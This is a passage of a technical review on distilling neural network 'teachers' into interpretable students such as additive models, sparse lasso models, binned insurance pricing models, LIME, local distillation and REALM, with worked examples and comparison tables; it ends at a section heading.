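A neural additive model can have several outputs more easily than boosted trees can, so a single student can copy a teacher that scores several classes or risks at once. Each feature gets a few subnetworks, and each output uses its own weighted sum of them, which still gives one curve per feature and output. Agarwal and colleagues tested this on six synthetic tasks that shared two of their three curves. With 2,500 training rows, the mean squared error was 1.083 for separate models and 0.712 for the shared model. The targets included added random noise, and if the reported figure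 of 5/6 is its standard deviation, the noise alone accounts for about 0.69 of each error. The shared model gained by averaging out noise across tasks. A student that copies exact outputs has much less noise to average out, so I expect a smaller gain.

Later designs reduce the computation the subnetworks need or replace them with decision trees. In the neural basis model of Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), all features share one network, which turns a number into a set of basis values. Each feature has its own weights on these values, much as in a spline, except that training also learns the basis. NODE-GAM, by Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021), uses decision trees with softened splits, which gradient descent can train like a network. It restricts each tree to one feature, or to two if the analyst wants pair terms. Either design could serve as a student with the same change of target.

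There is little direct evidence on how well any of these neural models would work in that role. Recent work with tabular foundation models mostly has other aims. Jia and colleagues report that TabPFN-2.5, a 2025 foundation model, is distilled into an ordinary network to speed up prediction. Their method, TabDistill, uses an earlier version of TabPFN to identify which features interact, then fits an explainable boosting machine with those interactions to the real labels rather than to TabPFN's outputs. The boosting machine's curves therefore describe the data.

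In one side experiment, Jia and colleagues did train an additive model on a teacher's predictions. They fitted a decision tree to synthetic data with 15 features, replaced the labels of 10,000 rows with the tree's predictions, and trained a boosting machine with pair terms on 70% of those rows. They varied the tree's depth from 1 to 10. TabPFN, trained on the same predictions, matched the tree more closely than the boosting machine did. This is unsurprising for deep trees, whose rules can combine many features. The test provides little evidence about copying a network, because the teacher was a tree and the students saw only its hard labels.

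### Students against other additive curves

People drew one-feature curves for networks long before they trained additive students. Tan and colleagues compared their students with three other ways of drawing such curves on five datasets. The teachers were ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. Deeper networks fitted the training data better but did worse on validation data.

Two of the datasets have numerical targets: bike rentals (17,000 rows and 12 features) and a lender's risk scores (42,506 rows and 22 features). The other three are classification problems. Magic has 19,000 telescope recordings with 10 features, Pneumonia has 14,199 patients with 46 features, and FICO has 9,861 credit records with 24 features. The researchers trained two students for each teacher, one from bagged boosted trees (SAT) and one from splines (SAS).

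The oldest alternative is partial dependence, the network's average output when every row has the same value z for one feature and keeps its own values for the rest:

PDⱼ(z) = (1/T) Σₜ F(xₜ with feature j set to z)

Partial dependence curves are nearly the same as the curves an additive student would learn from data with independently shuffled columns, which would include impossible applicants. They also require many more runs of the network. With 50 values per feature, the loan data would take about 47 million runs, while the student needs only one for each of the 42,506 rows.

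Another alternative starts from SHAP values, which divide a single prediction among the features. They are defined by revealing an applicant's features one at a time. After each step, the expected output is the network's average output with the revealed features fixed and the others drawn from the data. A feature's SHAP value is the change in expected output when it is revealed, averaged over every possible order. The values add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average output.

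Suppose a network outputs 1 for self-employed applicants with a mortgage and 0 for everyone else. Half of applicants are self-employed and, independently, half have a mortgage, so the average output is 0.25. For an applicant with both, revealing self-employment first raises the expected output from 0.25 to 0.5, and revealing it after the mortgage raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. The SHAP value of self-employment is the average of these two increases, 0.375. For a self-employed applicant without a mortgage, the same calculation gives 0.125. Tan and colleagues turn SHAP values into a curve by averaging them over all rows with the same value of the feature, a method they call gSHAP. In this example, the gSHAP value for being self-employed is 0.25.

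The last alternative, gGRAD, uses gradients. A feature's gradient is the slope of the network's output as that feature changes. gGRAD multiplies this slope by the feature's value to get a contribution, which is the change in output along the tangent line from zero to the applicant's value. It then averages these contributions at each feature value, as gSHAP does. The result is exact for a straight line but can be far off for a curve. If the output is x², the slope at 3 is 6, so the contribution is 18, twice the true value of 9.

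The table gives the root-mean-square error of each set of curves against the teacher's outputs. The scales differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a column make sense.

| Curves | Bikeshare | Loan | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree student (SAT) | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Spline student (SAS) | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
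| Averaged SHAP (gSHAP) | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Averaged gradients (gGRAD) | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The students have the lowest error on every dataset, but their lead varies a lot. On the loan data, the best alternative has more than twice their error. On FICO, all five methods are nearly tied, probably because many features in that data have almost straight curves. On Bikeshare, partial dependence is almost as good as a student, but neither copies the network well. The network's own error on real bike rentals was only 0.38, so a copy with an error of 0.92 misses much of what the network learned. Most of what it misses is probably interactions, such as the one between the hour and whether it is a working day. Capturing these requires pair terms like those Lou, Caruana and colleagues proposed in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (2013).

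The students were almost certain to win because they minimise squared error to the teacher on training rows, and the table reports the same error on similar rows. With enough data, the least-squares student is by definition the closest additive function to the teacher, so other curves can at best tie with it. The useful result is how far the other curves fall behind.

If the features were independent, the least-squares student, partial dependence and averaged SHAP values would all give the same curves, apart from estimation error. In the self-employment example, each method gives self-employed applicants a contribution of 0.25. The large gaps on the loan data therefore suggest that the features depend on one another and that the network combines them in ways a sum of curves can't reproduce. The gaps are smaller with a simpler teacher. For a network with eight hidden units, averaged SHAP values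 had an error of 1.28 on the loan data, compared with 1.15 for the tree student.

Some of partial dependence's error may simply come from how the revised paper centres the curves. It subtracts each curve's average over the distinct values of the feature, without weighting them by how many rows have each value. Suppose 90% of applicants have no previous bankruptcy, and a bankruptcy raises the output by 1. The unweighted method gives contributions of −0.5 and +0.5, which average −0.4 over the applicants when they should average zero, so every prediction is 0.4 too low. If the code follows the formula, partial dependence looks worse in the table than it should, since a student's training corrects any such shift automatically. But a constant shift can't explain all of the error, because it doesn't change how a model ranks cases, and on Magic the partial dependence curves ranked them worse than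 the tree student did, with an AUC of 82.8% on the real labels against 90.8%.

Averaged gradients can fail much more badly. On Magic, with the eight-unit teacher, their error was 35.4, while the students' was about 1.1. A few very steep places in the network were enough to ruin the average. Tan and colleagues found that 99% of the individual gradients were between −5.6 and 6, but three were above 1,000 and 13 were below −1,000.

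Accuracy on real outcomes is a slightly more independent test, because the students' training loss doesn't include it. On the loan data, the tree student's error was 2.35, compared with 4.31 for partial dependence, 5.10 for averaged SHAP values and 6.04 for averaged gradients. On Pneumonia and FICO, all the methods were close and the students had no clear advantage. On Pneumonia, for example, averaged SHAP values had an AUC of 82.3% and the tree student had 82.2%.

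Whether a student is the right tool depends on what its curves need to show, not just on its fidelity. Partial dependence curves show how the average output changes when one feature changes and the others stay as they are. A student's curves are the ones whose sum best predicts the output on the rows that actually occur. Tan and colleagues conclude that every method's way of dividing up interactions is valid and that no measurement can determine which is best.

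Individual SHAP values, before any averaging, add up to the network's own output by construction. Their error on real outcomes (0.37 for Bikeshare and 1.99 for the loan data) is therefore the network's error (0.38 and 1.91), apart from approximation in the calculation. This is why they seem to beat every method in the table, while averaged SHAP values have errors of 1.02 and 5.10. Individual values are a good way to divide up one applicant's prediction, but they don't form an additive model. The contribution of self-employment can be 0.375 for one applicant and 0.125 for another, and predicting for a new applicant means running the network again.

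## Training sparse linear students, globally and region by region

An additive student of a network with 22 features has 22 curves to inspect, while a sparse linear student may need only a handful of non-zero weights. Analysts usually train such a student with the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights. With the teacher's outputs as labels, it minimises

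(1/2T) Σₜ [F(xₜ) − b − Σⱼ wⱼxₜⱼ]² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

λ sets the strength of the penalty, which doesn't apply to the constant b. The size of a weight depends on the units of its feature, so the analyst first rescales every feature to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each weight is then the change in the student's output when its feature rises by one standard deviation.

### How the lasso drops features

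If the rescaled features are also uncorrelated, the solution has a simple formula. Let cⱼ be the average product of feature j and the teacher's output:

cⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ xₜⱼF(xₜ)

This is the weight that ordinary least squares would give the feature. The products of different features average to zero, so apart from a constant the objective becomes

Σⱼ [½(wⱼ − cⱼ)² + λ|wⱼ|]

Training can now choose each weight separately. For a positive weight, the slope of its term is wⱼ − cⱼ + λ, which is zero at wⱼ = cⱼ − λ. That solution is positive only if cⱼ is larger than λ. The same holds in mirror image for negative weights, and if cⱼ lies between −λ and λ, the best weight is exactly zero. Together:

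wⱼ = sign(cⱼ) × max(|cⱼ| − λ, 0)

This rule, known as soft-thresholding, moves each least-squares weight towards zero by λ, and sets weights of magnitude λ or less to zero. A penalty on squared weights would instead divide every weight by the same number, which makes them smaller but never zero.

Suppose least squares gives a loan network's student weights of 2.0 for debt ratio, 0.6 for recent credit applications and 0.2 for loan size, in logits. With a penalty of 0.5, the lasso weights are 1.5, 0.1 and 0. The penalty removes loan size, but it also cuts the weight for credit applications to a sixth of its original value. The three original weights account for a variance of 2.0² + 0.6² + 0.2² = 4.40 in the logit. The lasso weights differ from them by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, which loses a variance of 0.54, so the student keeps about 88% of the linear signal.

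The usual fix is to use the lasso only to select features, then fit ordinary least squares to the selected features. This restores the weights of 2.0 and 0.6 and loses only the 0.04 contributed by loan size, so the share rises to 0.99. Shrinkage helps when outcomes are noisy, but it is less useful for a student, and the restored weight of 0.6 shows how strongly the network responds to credit applications.

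The share of the linear signal that a student captures differs from its fidelity to the network. If the network's logits have a variance of 5.5, even the full linear student explains only 80% of it, and the refitted two-feature student explains 79%.

Correlated features have no such formula, but there is still an exact condition for a zero weight, which Craig and colleagues use in their proofs. Feature j gets a weight of zero if its average product with the residuals of a lasso fitted without it is between −λ and λ. A feature that carries much the same information as one already in the model will therefore often get a weight of zero, however much the teacher uses it, and a small change in the data can reverse which of the two the lasso keeps.

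### Choosing how many features to keep

An analyst rarely knows the right penalty in advance, so software fits the lasso for a series of penalties, from one large enough to remove every feature down to one near zero. This series of models is called the penalty path. In the loan example, the student has no features at penalties of 2.0 and above. Debt ratio enters just below 2.0, credit applications just below 0.6 and loan size just below 0.2. When features are correlated, one that has entered the model can also leave it as the penalty falls further.

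The standard way to choose a point on the path is cross-validation against the teacher's outputs, as when choosing how much to smooth a spline student. But cross-validation selects for the best predictions, not the shortest model. When there are many rows and little noise, even a tiny weight lowers the held-out error, so the chosen student may keep nearly every feature.

An analyst who wants a short model must decide how much fidelity to give up. A practical method is to refit the student whenever the set of features changes and compare the results. In the loan example, one feature keeps 0.91 of the linear signal, two keep 0.99 and three keep all of it, so most people would stop at two. Another option is to fix the number of features in advance, say at five or ten, and report the resulting fidelity.

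### Bins instead of curves

A linear student can approximate a curve if the analyst changes its features. Suppose the teacher's predicted accident risk falls steeply with a driver's age until 30 and is then nearly flat. A single weight for age can't reproduce this, but the analyst can replace age with yes-or-no features such as "under 22", "22 to 25" and "26 to 30", each with its own weight. The student is still a weighted sum, but its weights for age form a step function. Choosing the cut points is hard because too few bins miss the curve's shape and too many make the model long.

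Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, use the teacher to make the cuts. Their method, maidrr, is for insurers, who in most countries have to document their pricing models for a regulator. It computes the teacher's partial dependence curve for each feature and groups values where the curve has similar heights. For a feature with k groups, it minimises

Σ (share of rows with the value) × (curve − group average)² + λ log k

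where the sum runs over the feature's values. Ages must be next to each other to share a group, but categories such as car makes can combine freely. In a Norwegian portfolio, 41 makes became 11 groups. If the best number of groups is one, the feature has no effect left and drops out, so the same penalty that simplifies the curves also selects the features. The method then does something similar for the pairs of features that interact most strongly in the teacher.

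The final step is a Poisson regression, a linear model for the logarithm of an expected count. In the Norwegian example, the baseline policyholder is an older man with no limit on his annual mileage who lives in the second-riskiest of the model's four groups of regions. The logarithm of his expected claims per year is −2.40, which corresponds to 0.09 claims. The model adds 0.54 for a woman, adds 0.09 for a young driver and subtracts 0.76 for a limit of 8,000 kilometres. For a young woman with that limit in the same regions, the logarithm is therefore −2.40 + 0.54 + 0.09 − 0.76 = −2.53, which corresponds to 0.08 claims. An insurer can put the whole model in a spreadsheet and change a number that it is not allowed to use, such as the one for sex, which EU rules have excluded from insurance prices since 2012.

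Henckaerts and colleagues tested the method on six motor insurance portfolios with between 67,856 and 677,925 policyholders. The teacher was an ensemble of boosted trees, though any model could be used. They compared the binned model with two simpler surrogates, a linear model on the original features and a decision tree of depth four. The table gives averages over the six portfolios. Poisson deviance measures error for counts.

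| Surrogate | Labels | Increase in Poisson deviance over the teacher | R² against the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned model (maidrr) | real claims | 0.64% | 0.90 |
| Linear model | teacher's predictions | 4.79% | 0.75 |
| Decision tree | teacher's predictions | 1.97% | 0.78 |

In the table, the binned model matched the teacher better than the two surrogates that learned from the teacher's predictions, even though it took only its bins and interactions from the teacher and learned its weights from real claims. Bins and interactions evidently mattered more here than the choice of labels. On one large French portfolio, the linear surrogate captured only 30% of the variance in the teacher's predictions, while the binned model captured 78%. Some of this gap may come from the scale, because the binned model adds up its terms on a log scale, while the linear surrogate appears to add them up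 on the scale of the claims themselves.

A binned model trained on the teacher's predictions would probably copy the teacher even more closely, and it would be better for explaining the teacher. Henckaerts and colleagues wanted to replace the teacher, so it made sense to learn the weights from claims data.

*Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023) applied the same procedure to a teacher that combines a neural network with boosted trees. On held-out claims from three countries, the resulting models had slightly lower errors than linear models whose bins came from an ordinary additive model, although only the French difference was statistically significant. The distilled French model was not very sparse, with eight features and nine interactions, while its conventional counterpart had six features and no interactions.

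The paper also compares the French model with its teacher on three example drivers. The two models predict 0.020 and 0.021 claims for the low-risk driver, and 0.106 and 0.101 for the medium-risk driver. For the high-risk driver, a 72-year-old with a very bad claims record, the binned model predicts 0.361 and the teacher 0.519. Binning probably contributes to this gap, since everyone in the top bin gets the same weight and few policyholders have records this bad. Such an error has little effect on an average measure of fidelity, but it would change the driver's price by 30%.

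### Where a network is exactly linear

Without bins, a linear student of a curved teacher can fail completely. Suppose a network predicts the energy a building uses for heating and cooling from the outdoor temperature. Its output is zero at 18 degrees and rises by one unit for every degree above or below. If the temperatures in the data are spread evenly between 8 and 28 degrees, the best straight line is flat, so the lasso drops temperature from the student even though it is the only input the network uses. A zero weight in a linear student therefore means only that the feature adds no linear trend.

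The network in this example needs just two ReLU units, one that computes how far the temperature is above 18 degrees and one that computes how far it is below. Only one unit is active on each side of 18 degrees, so the output is exactly linear on each side, with a slope of 1 above and −1 below.

Every ReLU network has this structure, because each unit either passes its input on or returns zero. With two hidden layers, the network is

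F(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where the Ws are matrices of weights, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. As long as an input can change without switching any unit on or off, D₁ and D₂ stay the same, and the network is a linear model with weights W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. All inputs with the same pattern of active units form a region with flat sides, and these regions divide up the whole input space.

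An analyst with access to the parameters can therefore write down a linear model that matches the network exactly within any applicant's region. But the regions may be tiny. For a network with p features, L hidden layers and at most n units per layer, *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) cites an upper bound on the number of regions that grows like n to the power pL. The paper's network for Californian house prices has 8 features and two hidden layers with up to 256 units, so the bound is about 10³⁸. The real number is certainly far smaller, but a trained network can still have a different pattern for almost every row. An exact model that applies to only one house explains little. Its weights are also the network's gradients at that point, which can be extreme, as the averaged gradients on the telescope data showed.

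### LIME

A more useful local model covers a neighbourhood that is larger than one region but small enough for the network to be roughly linear. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME. To explain the prediction for one case, LIME creates altered versions of the case, runs the network on them and fits a sparse linear model that minimises

Σ_z π(z) [F(z) − S(z)]²

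with at most K non-zero weights. Here z runs over the altered versions, and π(z) is larger for versions closer to the original. LIME needs no real outcomes and no access to the network's parameters, so its models are students in the strict sense, each with its own small set of transfer data. The paper also describes a way to pick a few varied predictions whose explanations together give a rough view of the whole model.

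The result depends heavily on the size of the neighbourhood. At 23 degrees, the energy network has a slope of 1. A linear model fitted to temperatures between 22 and 24 recovers that slope exactly. One that gives equal weight to all temperatures between 13 and 33 has a slope of 0.69, because some of those temperatures are below 18. Both slopes are correct for their neighbourhoods, so readers need to know the neighbourhood to interpret the slope.

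The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also objects that the local model can be very different from the network and that every case needs a new fit. It adds that the weights don't change smoothly from one input to the next, so two nearly identical applicants could receive noticeably different explanations.

### Local distillation

LIME explains a prediction that the network has already made. Craig and colleagues want the local linear model to make the prediction itself, so that the person using it knows exactly how the number came about. Their method, local distillation, fits a separate lasso for every new case:

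1. Compare the cross-validated errors of an ordinary lasso and the teacher on real outcomes. Call the ratio of the lasso's error to the teacher's μ. If μ is 1 or less, the teacher is no better, so use the ordinary lasso for every case and stop.
2. Give each training row a weight that depends on how close the teacher's prediction for that row is to its prediction for the new case. The predictions for training rows are out-of-fold where necessary.
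3. Add one artificial row, which has the features of the new case and the teacher's prediction as its outcome.
4. Fit the lasso to the weighted rows, and use it to predict the new case.

In symbols, if x* is the new case, yₜ are the real outcomes and sₜ the weights of the training rows, which sum to 1, the fit minimises

½ Σₜ sₜ(yₜ − S(xₜ))² + (μ/(2√n)) (F(x*) − S(x*))² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The n in this formula is the effective sample size, 1/Σsₜ², which equals the number of training rows when the weights are equal and falls as they become more uneven. The penalty λ comes from the ordinary lasso in step 1, so nothing needs tuning for individual cases.

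Unusually, the method treats two cars as neighbours if the teacher predicts similar fuel economy for them, even if their features are quite different. A row whose prediction is one standard deviation away gets 37% of the weight of a row with the same prediction, and a row two standard deviations away gets 2%. Craig and colleagues point out that distances between predictions stay meaningful however many features there are, unlike distances between the features themselves, which become less useful in high dimensions.

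They illustrate the method on a dataset of cars with eight features, with TabPFN as the teacher and 235 cars for training. The mean squared error on 157 test cars was 10.81 for the ordinary lasso, 5.25 for TabPFN and 5.59 for the local students. The ordinary lasso assigned zero weight to both the number of cylinders and the engine displacement. In the local models, the number of cylinders helped predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars but not among the most efficient.

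In this example, the ratio μ was 2.03 and the median effective sample size was 141, so the artificial row had a weight of 2.03/√141 = 0.17. The real rows had a total weight of 1, so the artificial row counted as much as about 24 typical neighbours. These models are also not very local, since an effective sample size of 141 cars is 60% of the training set.

On 17 regression datasets of 159 to 4,177 rows, the local students taught by TabPFN always beat the ordinary lasso, by a median of 0.11 in R². They recovered a median of 94% of TabPFN's advantage over the lasso, and at least 72% on every dataset. The remaining gap to TabPFN was under 0.02 in R² on 14 of the 17 datasets. Removing either the neighbour weights or the artificial row usually made the predictions worse.

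These are strong predictive results, but they don't measure fidelity to TabPFN, the teacher. The student learns from real outcomes, and TabPFN influences it only through the choice of neighbours and one artificial row, so the student's weights can correct TabPFN's errors instead of reproducing them. To describe TabPFN, the student would have to be trained on TabPFN's predictions in place of the real outcomes.

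Even then, the weights might not describe how the teacher responds near the case in question. For example, the energy network outputs 5 at both 23 and 13 degrees, so when the method explains the 23-degree case, it treats warm and cool days as equally good neighbours. The upward slope on one side cancels the downward slope on the other. The fitted model correctly predicts 5 but gives temperature a weight of zero, so it doesn't show how the teacher responds to temperature near 23 degrees.

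A simulation by Craig and colleagues shows a milder version of this. They generated outcomes from the formula

y = (1 + x₃)x₁ + (1 − x₃)x₂ + 2x₃ + noise

in which the correct local weight for x₃ is 2 + x₁ − x₂. Across their settings, the average correlation between the fitted and correct weights was between 0.63 and 0.79 for x₁ and x₂, but only between 0.14 and 0.34 for x₃. Cases with very different values of x₁ − x₂ can have the same predicted outcome, so each local model averages over them.

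### Checking local weights with random refits

A small change in the data can change which features the lasso selects, and fitting hundreds of lassos gives this more chances to happen. Craig and colleagues therefore add a small random term to the objective, refit each local model 100 times and count how often each feature is selected. They use the largest amount of randomness that keeps the prediction error within 5% of its original value.

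For one car of average fuel economy, the local model kept seven of the eight features. Weight had a coefficient of −5.11 miles per gallon per standard deviation and survived every refit, while horsepower had a coefficient of −0.17 and survived 70% of them. Checking features by refitting matters more when there are many of them. A study of breast cancer tumours predicted the activity of one gene from 17,322 others. The median local model selected 94 genes, but typically only 15 survived more than 90% of the refits.

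A theorem in the paper limits how much a change in one training outcome can alter a feature's chance of selection. This limit tightens with more randomness and a larger effective sample size. The proof treats the neighbour weights and penalties as fixed, but changing an outcome could alter these too, so the guarantee covers only part of the instability. In simulations, keeping only features that were selected in more than 90% of refits cut the number of wrongly selected features from roughly 7–12 per case to fewer than 2.5, and kept at least 86% of the right ones.

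### REALM

Reading a separate model for every case takes a lot of work. REALM, a method from Cheng and colleagues, instead uses the on-and-off patterns of ReLU units to find a limited number of regions that many cases share. It has three stages.

The deep teacher has too many regions to work with, so REALM first distils it into a wide network with a single hidden layer, which has far fewer. On the tabular datasets this layer has 256 units. The training loss weights the teacher's outputs at 0.7 and the real outcomes at 0.3.

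REALM then records which of the 256 units are active for each row and clusters these patterns into K groups, called regimes. Two houses belong to the same regime if they activate mostly the same units, so the shallow network should apply a similar, roughly linear function to both. Because the shallow network's parameters are already fixed, the clustering can't create new regions to improve the predictions.

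Finally, REALM fits a linear model with a lasso penalty in each regime. Each prediction is a weighted average of these models' outputs, but one regime usually has nearly all the weight. REALM also trains a logistic regression to predict a case's regime from its features, so a reader can see why, for example, a house belongs to one regime rather than another.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on three tabular datasets and three image datasets. For the images, the linear models use features from a convolutional network instead of pixels. The table shows results for the tabular datasets, measured against real outcomes. Errors are root-mean-square errors. Lower errors and higher AUCs are better.

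| Model | Bike rentals (error) | California housing (error) | Forest cover type (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear model | 203.5 | 0.830 | 0.937 |
| REALM | 142.3 | 0.608 | 0.963 |
| Shallow network | 90.4 | 0.525 | 0.991 |
| Deep teacher | 89.5 | 0.515 | 0.995 |
| Number of regimes | 50 | 150 | 30 |

The shallow network is almost as accurate as the teacher, so nearly all the loss in accuracy comes from replacing it with linear models. REALM beat every other interpretable model in the comparison, but at least one of them seems to have been a weak baseline. The additive model had an error of 1.050 on the housing data, worse than the lasso's 0.830, even though a linear model is an additive model whose curves are straight lines. In experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, additive models reached an error of about 0.56 on Californian house prices, which is better than REALM's and needs only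 one curve per feature.

Cheng and colleagues measure accuracy on real outcomes, not how closely the regional models match the teacher, but their figures still give a lower bound on the mismatch. On bike rentals, REALM's error is about 53 rentals an hour larger than the teacher's, so its predictions must differ from the teacher's by at least that much in root-mean-square terms. If those differences are unrelated to the teacher's own errors, the figure is about 111, which is large for a copy of a network whose own error is under 90.

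REALM also copies the teacher only indirectly. The regimes come from the shallow network rather than the teacher, and the linear models learn mostly from real outcomes. The teacher labels only the synthetic rows that REALM adds to small regimes on the tabular data. As with local distillation, an analyst could turn the method into a proper surrogate by training the linear models on the teacher's outputs.

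Its linear models are not particularly sparse either. In the largest regime, they kept all 8 housing features, all 54 forest features and on average 17 of the 19 bike features. The housing model has 150 regimes, and therefore about 1,200 weights to read. The logistic regression meant to explain the regimes does so fairly poorly, with an AUC of 0.738. Using fewer regimes doesn't always increase the error, though. On bike rentals, the error was lowest with 10 regimes, at 134.7.

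### What many local models cost

A global linear student has one weight for debt, while a collection of local students may have hundreds, and these can conflict. In REALM's housing model, the weight for the age of the houses is +0.74 in one regime and −0.33 in another. The difference may be a real pattern that a global model would average away, or it may be noise, since each regime has only a fraction of the data. To find out, the analyst has to check whether the difference persists in a new sample or under a different clustering.

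Local weights are also less reliable for predicting what would happen if a feature changed. In a global linear student, adding one standard deviation of debt always changes the output by the weight for debt. In REALM, the same change can move an applicant into another regime with different weights. In local distillation, it changes the teacher's prediction and therefore which neighbours are selected, so the altered applicant gets a new model. A lender can't rely on the original weights to tell an applicant how much less debt would be enough for approval, and has to run the whole procedure again.

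Grouping similar models recovers some of the overview. Craig and colleagues cluster the weights of their 157 car models, repeat this for the random refits, and put cars together if they usually end up in the same cluster. This gives three groups of cars, which a person can compare. But the groups only summarise the local models, and each car's prediction still uses its own weights.

For an insurer or a regulator, a more basic difference is that the binned model is a fixed table that someone can inspect before it sets any prices. With local distillation, a customer's model doesn't exist until the customer applies, and producing it requires the teacher and the training data. An inspector can read some of these models but can't read them all in advance.

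## What the curves reveal about the teacher

An additive student is a fixed set of curves, so a person can read all of it before the network scores anyone. Interpreting the curves takes some care because a bump or plateau can come from the network, gaps in the data or the student's fitting method.

### Reading a curve

Since centred curves average zero over the rows, a height of zero means an average contribution rather than no effect. Suppose one loan applicant in ten has been bankrupt, and a bankruptcy raises the network's logit by 1. The centred curve gives +0.9 to applicants with a bankruptcy and −0.1 to the rest. The −0.1 looks negligible only because most applicants have no bankruptcy. Differences between heights are safer to read than the heights themselves, because they don't depend on where the zero is.

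If the teacher predicts a quantity such as a house price, the vertical axis has the same units as that quantity. For a classifier, the axis is normally in logits. InterpretML's *What the FAQ*, part of the documentation for a package that fits explainable boosting machines, warns that differences of 1 or 2 are large on this scale. A difference of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a difference of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. Plots often stretch each curve to fill its own panel, so a feature that the network practically ignores can look as important as one it relies on, unless the reader checks the axis.

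Where a curve is steep, a small change in the feature goes with a large change in the output. At a jump, two nearly identical applicants get noticeably different contributions. The network may have learned such a threshold, but the fitting method can also create one. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) shows that curves from nine ways of fitting additive models to the same intensive-care records can differ considerably, even between two methods that both use boosted trees. One of the nine tends to produce flat stretches because it penalises differences between neighbouring values. To check a suspicious jump, an analyst can train a tree student and a spline student on the same network outputs. If the spline climbs steeply where the trees jump, the jump probably comes from the network.

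A flat stretch in a curve can mean that the network ignores the feature over that range, or that the data contain nothing there. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes a boosting machine that predicts death from pneumonia. Its curve for heart rate is flat at +0.22 between 38 and 125 beats a minute, a range in which no patient in the data had a recorded heart rate. Without knowing this, a reader could conclude that a normal heart rate raises the odds of dying by 25%. For 91% of patients, the heart rate was missing because it was normal, and the records gave it as zero. The curve is lowest at zero (−0.04).

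That model learned from real deaths, but Chen and colleagues expect a neural network trained on the same records to fill the gap in a similar way. A student fitted to the network's outputs on those patients would fill the gap by its own method, so its plateau would not show what the network does there. To find out, an analyst would have to run the network on made-up patients with heart rates between 38 and 125.

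InterpretML makes such gaps easier to notice by drawing a histogram of the data beneath each curve. It also draws error bars, which are wide where small changes to the training data could have changed the curve a lot. The documentation's example shows a curve for age in a dataset on incomes, and the bars widen above 70, where the dataset has few people.

Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, object that the usual error bars have only a heuristic justification, and derive confidence intervals for each curve from a mathematical theory. The theory assumes that the target is an additive function plus independent random noise. That can be a reasonable model of real outcomes, but an additive student's errors in fitting a network's outputs come mostly from interactions, not noise. A band around a student's curve mainly shows how much the curve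 depends on the sample of transfer data. A narrow band doesn't imply high fidelity, since the student can miss the same interaction in every sample.

### More than an importance score

Many explanation methods give each feature a single importance score. An analyst can compute such a score from a curve by averaging the curve's absolute height over the rows, but can't reconstruct the curve from the score. Suppose only 1% of applicants have been bankrupt, and a bankruptcy raises the logit by 2. The curve is at +1.98 for these applicants and −0.02 for everyone else, so its average absolute height is about 0.04. A feature that adds 0.04 for half of the applicants and subtracts 0.04 for the other half gets the same score, even though it barely changes anyone's predicted odds and a bankruptcy multiplies them by more than seven.

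An importance score also leaves out the direction and shape of a feature's effect. In the bike-rental data, the hour of the day is the most important feature, but only the curve shows that rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes.

### Network or data?

A student learns only from the network's outputs, but these resemble the outcomes the network was trained on. A plausible curve could therefore reflect the data and contain nothing specific to the network. Tan and colleagues tested this with a function whose curves they knew:

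F₁(x) = 3x₁ + x₂³ − π^(x₃) + exp(−2x₄²) + 1/(2 + |x₅|) + x₆ log|x₆| + √(2|x₇|) + max(0, x₇) + x₈⁴ + 2cos(πx₈)

Every feature is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Two further features, x₉ and x₁₀, have no effect on the function. The researchers trained two networks on 50,000 samples. The network with two layers of 512 units had a root-mean-square error of 0.14 on test data, and the network with eight units had an error of 0.48. The function's values have a standard deviation of about 2.4, so even the small network explains about 96% of their variance.

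The tree and spline students copied the large network with errors of 0.08 and 0.07, and both copied the small network with an error of 0.14. The two students' curves were almost identical for each network but clearly differed between networks. The large network's curves followed the true curves closely except at some sharp changes, while the small network's curves matched only their rough outline. The curves for x₉ and x₁₀ stayed near zero.

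The revised paper adds a control that provides the best evidence in either version that the curves describe the teacher. An additive model trained directly on the true function's values had an error of 0.02 against that function. The tree students, fitted by the same method, had errors of 0.12 when they copied the large network and 0.46 when they copied the small one. Since the method can reproduce the true curves almost perfectly, Tan and colleagues conclude that the defects in the students' curves come from the networks.

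Because the true function is additive, the large network's error consists of mistakes in its curves and interactions that the function doesn't have. The student can copy only the mistakes in the curves. For a least-squares student, the squares of the two parts of the error add up to the square of the whole. Taking the student's copying error from the earlier version of the experiment gives 0.12² (curves) + 0.08² (interactions) ≈ 0.14² (whole error). So roughly a third of the network's squared error comes from the interactions. The student leaves them out, which is why it is slightly more accurate than its teacher.

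The conditions were favourable because the features were independent and the true function had no interactions. When the researchers added interactions to the function, the students' copying error rose to 0.35.

They also used the curves to predict where each network would be more or less accurate. For the large network, they chose inputs at which its curves differed from the true ones, for example with x₄, x₅ and x₇ at 0 and x₆ at 0.3. Its error on these inputs was 0.17, compared with 0.14 overall. For the small network, they chose inputs at which its curves matched the true ones, and its error was 0.42, compared with 0.48 overall.

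Both differences are in the predicted direction, but they are small. The paper gives no margin of error for them, and it reports neither easy inputs for the large network nor hard inputs for the small one. Large differences were perhaps unlikely, because errors in several curves can cancel. The test adds little to the fidelity figures, since a student that stays within about 0.08 of the network will share most of its larger errors. The test also requires the true curves, so nobody can repeat it on real data.

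### Planted changes in real data

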